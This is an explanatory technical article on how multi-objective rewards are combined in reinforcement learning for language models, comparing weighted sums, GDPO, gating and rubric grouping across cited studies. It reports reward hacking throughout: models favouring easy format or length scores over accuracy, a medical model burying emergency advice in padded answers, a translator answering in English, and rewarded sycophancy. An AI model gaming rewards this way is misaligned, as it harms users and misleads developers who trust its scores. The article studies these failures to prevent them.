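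$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

At step 40, accuracy averaged 0.09, and format and length averaged about 0.94 each if they shared their total equally. With the settings used for mathematics ($k_s = 5$, $\lambda = 1$), and if no average were changing, accuracy would receive a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.06 each. The wrong, well-formatted response would then earn 0.13, and the 2,900-token correct one would earn 2.90. In an actual run, the weights shift more gradually because each running average keeps nine-tenths of its previous value at every step.

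Adaptive weights reached an average accuracy of 60.7 per cent on three test sets, against 37.5 per cent for equal weights. Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which reached 45.9 per cent. Under those weights, a correct response that fails on format and length earns 1.5, the same as a wrong response that does well on both. A fixed weight on accuracy larger than the other two combined would break the tie, but they tested only this one unequal ratio. The experiment therefore shows that equal weights failed, but not that every fixed weighting would.

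The size of the failure also depended on the training algorithm. When Yuan and colleagues used PPO with the same three scores and equal weights, accuracy ended at 54.3 per cent, only slightly below the untrained model's 55.9 per cent. In most of their comparisons they ran each method only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Adaptive weighting still uses a weighted sum at every step. It sets no minimum for accuracy, and it lowers the weight on accuracy again as accuracy catches up with the other scores.

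### Medical answers that covered more and suited users less

In the mathematics runs, the failing objective was one of the scores in the sum, and plotting accuracy separately would have revealed the problem. A failure is harder to notice if the reward doesn't directly measure what went wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the most thorough account of such a case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. A judge checked each response against a rubric that typically had 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum. They trained the model for 300 steps using GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

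They then evaluated the model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and reported two scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind of checklist used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, never used in training, for whether the response gets the main decision right for the user.

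Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A larger model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and tested it every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness had occurred by step 50.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before training. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the evaluation judge, failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion required that any emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

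The untrained model is an imperfect standard because it scored well on appropriateness partly by giving conservative answers that failed most of the detailed criteria. Some loss of appropriateness might be acceptable in exchange for more complete advice. But developers usually report coverage, which would have shown only the gain in completeness.

### Testing the reward before training

The researchers could see this incentive in the reward before they trained anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to mimic the behaviour of trained models, and measured how the reward changed. They repeated the test with three alternative rewards. The first kept the wording of the original criteria but required every criterion in a group to be met. The second was implicit aggregation, which gives the whole response a single rating. The third was their full method,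 which rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that fails the whole group.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Single rating | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
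| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Changes are in points out of 100, and the paraphrase row indicates how much the judge's verdicts shift when the meaning stays the same. Under the weighted sum, mentioning one more relevant item gained 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lost 0.9. If the two effects are additive, an answer that omits the advice and names an extra item could score about 6 points higher.

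This happens because a sum gives each criterion a fixed value, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the model can already produce the reminder.

Grouping changes the value of each criterion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of its group. If the criteria are independent, improving $p_i$ slightly raises the expected reward at the rate

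$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the same group. Take a group of five criteria with equal weights. If the model meets each of the other four half the time, improving the fifth is worth about 0.3 times as much as under the sum. If it meets each of the other four 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement is worth about 3.3 times as much. The reward from an isolated mention nearly disappears, and completing a nearly complete group becomes much more valuable.

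The last row of the table is less favourable to grouping. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score no more with grouped criteria than with the sum, and only slightly more with the full method. This is probably because many groups had already failed before the edit, so their scores were already zero and could not fall further.

### Length, weights, drift and judges

The researchers tested several other explanations by retraining the model with one change at a time:

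| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Single rating of the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
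| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Response length seems to explain little of the difference. Halving the response limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed appropriateness. In a separate blind comparison, with answers from both the full method and the weighted sum limited to 2,048 tokens, the judge preferred the full method in 83 per cent of the medical pairs in which it chose a winner.

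Reweighting didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting or duplicate criteria, and made needless tests count against a response. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, within the range of the original runs.

The penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model learned little. At $\beta = 0.04$ the answers were nearly as short as the untrained model's, and most of the gain in coverage was lost. At $\beta = 0.01$ the weighted sum scored only 27.9 on appropriateness, while the full method with the same penalty scored 48.0 with a coverage of 30.5. At $\beta = 0.04$ the full method led by 4.3 points, less than the minimum of 5 that the researchers had predicted in a preregistered test.

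Appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained the model to imitate example responses that came with the same rubric collection, so the training data wasn't harmful in itself.

The choice of evaluation judge mattered more. The scores above came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-luna, from another developer, gave much lower scores but ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order. With a third judge, from the same family as the one used in training, the loss on appropriateness was only 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the gain on coverage was 17.7 points, compared with 5.5. A developer who relied on the third judge would have seen a large gain in coverage and a modest loss in appropriateness.

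None of these judges is a physician. On HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

The changes to aggregation had a much clearer effect. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and each of its three runs scored higher than all three runs with the weighted sum. The full method also rewrites the criteria, so this comparison is the study's cleanest evidence that summing them caused part of the damage.

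It is weaker evidence for strict requirements. The single rating, which has no threshold, did as well as the full method. Giving each group a score from 0 to 3 also did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. However, none of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds the results.

Every version still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The full method adds scores across groups, so extra material can still earn reward. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

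The results also varied by subject. The researchers compared four domains, using 200 prompts in each and measuring appropriateness with general criteria, such as whether a response addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. After training on the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Blind judges who saw no rubric also preferred the trained writing model almost every time. The researchers found that naming an item earned almost no credit under the writing rubrics, but they consider the improvement unexplained.

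In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, and only the rewritten version helped much. The judges also disagreed about whether training had made the science answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 15 and the untrained model's in 151. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently weighed those qualities differently.

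### Incomplete rubrics and lenient judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already observed a similar reversal and explained it differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they separate two causes: judges that pass criteria a response hasn't met, and rubrics that leave out important faults. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, again with a weighted sum, using either a weak or a strong judge to provide the reward. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

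To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. Much of what the model learned from the weak judge was therefore how to get credit for criteria it hadn't met.

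Lenient judging probably played some part in the previous study too, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't test this directly. Its researchers changed the judge used for evaluation but kept the same one for training. Before training on the weighted sum, the judge related to the training judge passed 27.5 per cent of all the physicians' criteria checked when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training, it did so for about 45 per cent.

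The problem persisted with a stronger judge. In the medical run with that judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. About 90 per cent of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Training raised the pass rate on the first kind from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate on the second fell from 51.6 to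 49.6 per cent. They describe this evidence as correlational and ran each configuration only once.

The two explanations are compatible. Mahmoud and colleagues never changed how they combined the criteria, so their results can't show how much the sum contributed. Another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helps separate the causes. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. They gave it substantial weight, equal to an average group's.

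With the weighted sum still in place, adding the extra criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost the same improvement as grouping the original criteria. It also raised the score from 36.7 to 44.1 when added to the single rating, and from 36.8 to 43.1 when added to the full method. A more complete rubric and a different way of combining its criteria each recovered part of the loss, and together they recovered more than either did alone. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

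Lenient judges also create a problem for grouped criteria. In 36 per cent of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the judge passed a criterion with several required elements although some were missing. A group of criteria that must all hold is also a requirement with several elements.

### A search agent with five scores

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions using a search tool. The reward added a score for correctness, based on the answer's overlap with the reference answer, to a score for using the retrieved text. It subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The model could earn the score for using retrieved text and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

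At step 500 the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 per cent of test questions, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9 per cent, while the training score had risen to about 0.50. At step 1,302 the run broke down, and the agent produced overlong responses. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit hadn't caused the problem.

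Verma blames the structure of the reward and argues that new weights would only move the problem. The remedy was a smooth gate that multiplies the four behavioural terms by a factor close to zero when the answer is wrong. This diagnosis fits the mathematics results, but the measurements are too uncertain to give it strong support. Two later evaluations of the same version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma hasn't explained this gap, which is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9.

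The follow-up experiments also make the sum look less dangerous than the original run did. In a later test without the gate, the agent performed worse than with it, but its training did not break down. An agent rewarded only for correctness did worse still. It began sending large numbers of pointless searches, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

### When the combination rule made no difference

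An earlier experiment found no sign that the combination rule mattered. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate reward models for 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and conciseness, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Williams then combined their scores in seven ways:

- a weighted sum
- the lowest score
- a soft minimum
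- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores
- a lower quantile, which reflects the weakest third of the scores
- the median
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the 12th root

All seven produced better models than training with a single reward model, but the differences among the seven were indistinguishable from noise.

The design made it hard to detect a difference. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, which has roughly a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-2-7B and may have been too weak to find the shortcuts that later models found. Some of the principles were also fairly strongly correlated. If a response that scores well on one objective tends to score well on the rest, most sensible rules rank responses similarly, and a weighted sum can hide little.

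The evaluation could also have hidden differences between the rules. GPT-4-Turbo chose the better of two responses overall, and an overall verdict can trade one quality against another just as a sum does. Two models could win equally often while one was more accurate and the other more polite. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a likely example. It correlated only weakly with the other principles, and when Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, it was the only principle with a negative weight. People had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response, so the weighted sum rewarded sycophancy. A separate sycophancy score for each trained model might have revealed a difference between the rules that an overall win rate could easily miss.

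Later experiments support the explanation based on correlation. When Yuan and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from one reward model, the three rose together, and equal weights gave final scores within a point of their adaptive method. A weighted sum can also work when the model can satisfy every objective. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights by training stage, but in one of its tool-use experiments, fixed and adaptive weights gave similar final scores on both format and correctness. Both scores were near their maximum, so neither could improve much more at the other's expense. The experiment also normalised each score separately before adding them, which may have helped.

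A weighted sum is therefore most likely to hide failures when some objectives are much easier to improve than others and developers watch only the total. The mathematics model could learn a format faster than it could learn to solve problems, and the medical model could name a relevant item more easily than it could make the right decision. Plotting each score separately would have exposed the mathematics model's failure within five steps. It would not have been enough for the medical model, because the rubrics had no criterion for whether important advice was buried. The researchers saw that problem only when they tested the model on criteria not used in training.

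## Why do the chosen weights not control what the model learns?

In GRPO, an objective's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores differ between the responses in a group. Safety with a weight of 0.8 can therefore matter less than helpfulness with a weight of 0.2, although the developer who chose those weights probably expects it to matter four times as much.

### From chosen weight to effective weight

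Let $r_{ij}$ be the score of response $j$ on objective $i$. Within one group, the scores on objective $i$ have mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, called the spread below. Each score can be restated as the number of spreads it lies above or below the mean:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - m_i}{s_i}$$

GRPO adds the weighted scores, subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the spread of the totals, $s_R$. Since $r_{ij} - m_i = s_i z_{ij}$, the advantage of response $j$ is

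$$A_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i (r_{ij} - m_i)}{s_R} = \sum_i \frac{w_i s_i}{s_R}\, z_{ij}$$

An objective's effective weight is therefore its chosen weight times its spread, divided by the spread of the total. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of objectives.

Suppose safety has a spread of 0.1 and helpfulness, scored by a reward model on a wider scale, has a spread of 1.0. The intended priority of 4 to 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for safety against 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 for helpfulness, or 1 to 2.5. The following group has these spreads:

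| Safety | Helpfulness | Weighted total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.32 | +1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | −0.56 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.16 | +0.56 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 | −1.30 |

Training makes the helpful but less safe response more likely and the safe but less helpful one less likely, even though safety has four-fifths of the weight.

This comes from adding the weighted scores, not from dividing by $s_R$, which changes both effective weights by the same factor. The developer's weights make one point of safety worth four points of helpfulness, but these responses differ by only 0.2 points on safety and by 2 points on helpfulness. Giving safety four times the influence of helpfulness in this group would take a ratio of 40 to 1 between the chosen weights, and that ratio would be wrong for the next group if its spreads were different.

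*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures an objective's influence by the correlation between its scores and the advantage. When the objectives are uncorrelated, this equals the effective weight, which is 0.37 for safety and 0.93 for helpfulness in the example. If safer responses tend to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two scores, the correlation between safety and the advantage falls to about −0.11, so training favours less safe responses on balance.

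Ichihara and colleagues observed this kind of imbalance when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese. They scored translations for accuracy and readability, and the readability scores had the larger spread. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and received 0.99 for readability. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers divided each score by its own spread before adding, accuracy ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8 per cent of the time. With two other models, ordinary GRPO beat the untrained version, but by less than their method did.

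### When every response gets the same score

When a whole group scores the same on an objective, the spread of the scores is zero. The objective then has no effect on the advantages, and raising its weight doesn't change that. This happened with accuracy in the mathematics runs.

This is a particular problem for rare failures. If 1 per cent of responses fail a safety check, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no failure, and in those groups the check has no effect. The developer may have given safety a large weight because failures are serious, but that weight affects training only in the other 8 per cent of groups.

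The objectives that still vary also become more influential. If only helpfulness varies, then $s_R = 0.2\,s_i$ and the effective weight of helpfulness is exactly 1, as it would be if the developer had chosen a weight of 0.001. A small weight on an easy objective therefore does little to limit that objective's influence on hard prompts, where the sampled answers are often all wrong and differ only in format or length.

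Girgis and colleagues found a similar pattern with an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava. When they added the scores before normalising them, a weight of only 0.01 on the lava penalty made the agent avoid lava almost completely, and larger weights made little further difference. This is probably because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so in many groups only the lava penalty varies. When they normalised each score separately, the agent's behaviour changed more gradually with the weight, and it reached the goal more often.

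### Normalising each objective separately

Adding the scores first also discards information about how many objectives a response satisfied. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows this with two responses and two pass-or-fail scores. Whether the responses' totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO gives the lower response an advantage of −1 and the higher one +1. (The paper reports −0.71 and +0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) A response that passes both checks when the other fails both therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that is ahead by only one check.

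Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), reverses the order of the steps. It first normalises each objective within the group and then applies the weights:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, z_{ij}$$

A final step normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of objectives. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the same separate normalisation without the batch step. Liu and colleagues found that adding the batch step made training more stable.

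With equal weights of 1, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −2 and +2 before the batch step, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1. In the safety and helpfulness example, the safe but less helpful response now gets 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the helpful but less safe one gets −0.6. The weights keep their intended ratio whenever both objectives vary.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, where a model must make the right calls in the right format, and on mathematics, where it had to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. The AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. All figures are percentages:

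| Model and task | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better in every row, and the tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. On the AIME, both methods shortened the answers but left accuracy below the untrained model's, and GDPO lowered it less. Differences on the easier mathematics tests were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. In a coding experiment with three objectives, programs from the two models passed about the same share of test cases, but the GDPO model's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit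 less often.

A simpler change, keeping the sum but no longer dividing by its spread, did not work. The tool-calling model got the format right 0 per cent of the time.

*Two is better than one* (2026) provides independent support. It compares two ways of training a small model on two rewards, one based on the model's own certainty, differing only in whether the rewards were normalised before or after being added. Accuracy held its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when the rewards were added first.

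### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

GDPO still adds the normalised scores, so a high score on one objective can still make up for a low score on another. In the earlier group of four, one answer scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on safety, another scores 0.6 on both, and the other two score 0.2 on both. With equal weights of 1, GDPO gives the balanced answer 2.10 and the unsafe one 1.29 before the batch step. This is better than GRPO, which ties the two answers, but training still reinforces the unsafe one. A gate at 0.5 made that answer less likely.

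GDPO also fails to distinguish some cases. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 1 and 2, so the advantages don't show whether the better response passes every check or only one. When three responses each pass exactly one of two checks, Liu and colleagues' formula with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero, because whenever one score is above its mean the other is below its mean by the same amount. This contradicts their statement that GDPO can separate the three responses.

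*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and that conflicting objectives can still interfere with each other's updates. An experiment by Girgis and colleagues on school mathematics problems illustrates the risk. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged only 127 tokens per solution and answered 76.8 per cent of the problems correctly, while a model trained with correctness as a constraint averaged 257 tokens and answered 88.7 per cent correctly. A smaller weight on length might have narrowed the gap.

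Normalisation also discards the size of the differences between scores. If four responses score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 on safety, the last gets a normalised score of +1.73, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scores, but separate normalisation gives it the full weight of the objective.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in a prompt's normalised update grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example in which a model recommends lists of items and its reward depends on how many people named them. If only one list in a group contains a named item, that list gets the same advantage whether one of 40 people named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that also controlled the length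 of the lists trained normally. The researchers describe this amplification of a single vote as a worst case.

### Judges separate some criteria more clearly than others

The spread of a score depends on the judge as well as the responses. Fluency may be easy to recognise and sound reasoning hard, so a judge may give fluent and clumsy responses very different scores for fluency, but give well-reasoned and poorly reasoned responses similar scores for reasoning.

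Fan and colleagues measured how much this matters when developers add graded judge scores. They write the score on criterion $k$ as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that don't, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the judge's error on this response. The margin $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the average scores of responses that meet the criterion and those that don't. With equal weights, meeting a criterion raises the total in proportion to its margin, so equal weights give unequal influence. For the judge Mistral-7B, the margins averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

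Subtracting $a_k$ and dividing by $\Delta_k$ equalises the margins, so that meeting any criterion adds exactly 1 on average, but it made the rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tested it. They used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have during training, and counted a group as correctly ranked if responses that met more criteria always received higher totals. The share of correctly ranked groups fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. It also fell with a second judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and on a second dataset, where that judge's share fell from 36.99 to 21.95 per cent.

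Dividing by a small margin magnifies the judge's errors, which partly explains the loss. Suppose a judge has a margin of 20 on one criterion and 2 on another, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on both. Only one of two responses meets the first criterion, and neither meets the second. Before equalising, their totals differ by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the judge almost never ranks them wrongly. After equalising, they differ by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, nearly all of it from errors on the second criterion. If the errors are normally distributed, the judge now ranks the pair wrongly about 24 per cent of the time.

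When two responses differ only on the second criterion, equalising reduces the error rate, but only from 31 to 24 per cent. A small margin can mean that the judge cannot assess a criterion reliably, and it is then sensible to give that criterion less influence. But the developer may still consider it the most important one, and rescaling cannot supply information that the judge doesn't have.

Unequal margins do cause mistakes. The judge ranked a pair correctly 99.00 per cent of the time when the margins favoured the better response, compared with 86.44 per cent when they favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit the influence of extreme scores instead of equalising the margins. For each group, they divide the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, take the median of each, and clip any score outside the range between the two medians. This raised the share of correctly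 ranked groups from 75.30 to 77.22 per cent.

The effect on training was larger. A model trained on the clipped scores reached 52.24 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.83 for one trained on the raw scores and 43.32 before training. Both trained results are averages over three runs. In the ranking tests, however, correctness is defined by the number of criteria met, so those tests measure how well a method recovers an unweighted sum.

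### Would better-chosen weights be enough?

Researchers have had a similar argument about multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. The simplest method adds up the tasks' losses, the error measures that training reduces. By 2022, many researchers had proposed specialised optimisers that rebalance the tasks during training, often by computing a separate update for each task.

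*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that no specialised optimiser consistently beat a plain, equally weighted sum when training included standard techniques against overfitting. In the reinforcement learning tests, Kurin and colleagues first normalised the rewards from different tasks, so their defence of the plain sum doesn't extend to scores on very different scales.

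Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, 2022) defended tuned weights rather than equal ones. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied French's share of the training examples from 10 to 90 per cent. Each specialised optimiser reached a trade-off that some fixed share could also reach. They attributed earlier reports of improvement partly to poorly tuned baselines, since trying only a few learning rates changed the results 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did.

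Later work supports tuned weights more than equal ones. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) tested harder combinations of tasks, including predicting 11 properties of molecules. Compared with training a separate network for each property, performance was 135.7 per cent worse with equal weights, 53.66 with well-chosen fixed weights and 53.62 with the best specialised optimiser. But they obtained the fixed weights by running a specialised optimiser first. Weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results between about 50 and 95 per cent worse.

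Finding good weights is still the main practical difficulty. *AutoScale* (2025) calls it a major open challenge, because even efficient searches need several training runs. *SIMS* (Chen and Liu, 2026) found that several existing ways of combining losses still favour tasks with larger loss values, although multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which solutions are Pareto optimal. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights were fairly consistent across network sizes, so developers may be able to search for them on small models.

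*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows theoretically that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions when a network is too small to fit every task. With enough capacity, the Pareto front shrinks to a single point, and any positive weights reach it. Large language models have a great deal of capacity, but capacity doesn't help if the objectives themselves conflict, as thoroughness and brevity do.

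These studies are good evidence that a developer who tries many weights and checks every task can do well with a weighted sum. They are weaker evidence about GRPO, where an objective's influence depends on how much its scores vary among the model's responses, which changes during training and differs between prompts. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates how small the weight on an easy secondary reward must be to keep it from displacing the main one. This limit varies by prompt and is zero for some, so no positive weight is safe for all prompts. In the paper's experiments, changing the weights affected when the secondary reward took over, but not the final result of training.

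Even weights that match the developer's priorities exactly may not help if the judge is unreliable. In another test by Fan and colleagues, the correct ranking depended on a weighted count, with 3 points for a hard requirement and 1 for a soft one. Applying those same weights to the judge's scores, instead of equal ones, lowered the share of correctly ranked groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. Every drop was less than one percentage point. Weights learned from labelled examples did better in nine of the ten settings, but a developer would need labelled examples to learn them.

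In their mathematics task, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. They expected the model to put correctness first and exceed the length limit more often. But on the AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so even a weak incentive was enough for the model to learn to do so. The weights had a more predictable effect once Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers.

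## What happens when a response must meet each requirement to earn its reward?

Liu and colleagues added a gate to an ordinary weighted sum by giving the length reward only to correct answers. A gate keeps a model from earning an easy reward while it fails at something harder. The main drawback is that a response below the threshold earns little or nothing for what it did well, so it provides less information for training.

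### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu and colleagues replace the easier reward with

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the threshold on the harder one. In their mathematics task, an answer earns 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, and $t$ is 1. With equal weights, the totals are:

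| Answer | Ordinary sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short enough | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short enough | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary sum of the correctness and length rewards gives a short wrong answer the same total as a long correct one. If only correct answers can get the length reward, every correct answer gets a higher total than every wrong one, regardless of the weight on length.

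Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with and without the gate, using both GRPO and GDPO. AMC and MATH are easier mathematics tests than the AIME, and all figures are percentages:

| Test | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
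| AMC | Accuracy | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| | Over the length limit | 57.2 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| MATH | Accuracy | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| | Over the length limit | 26.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

With GDPO, adding the gate raised accuracy on the AIME from below the untrained model's to above it, and most answers still stayed within the limit. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only on the AIME. On the other four tests, accuracy stayed the same or fell by about a point, although many more answers ran over the limit. The gate therefore worked much better when the two scores also had comparable influence.

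The gate probably causes part of the increase in overlong answers. A wrong answer now earns nothing whether it is 3,000 or 8,000 tokens long, so training does not favor shorter wrong answers.

Verma used a smooth version of the same idea for the search agent whose accuracy had fallen during training. If $f$ is the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the reward for using retrieved text minus the three penalties for bad searching, the new reward is

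$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,a$$

The factor $f\sigma(f)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and about 0.73 for a perfect answer.

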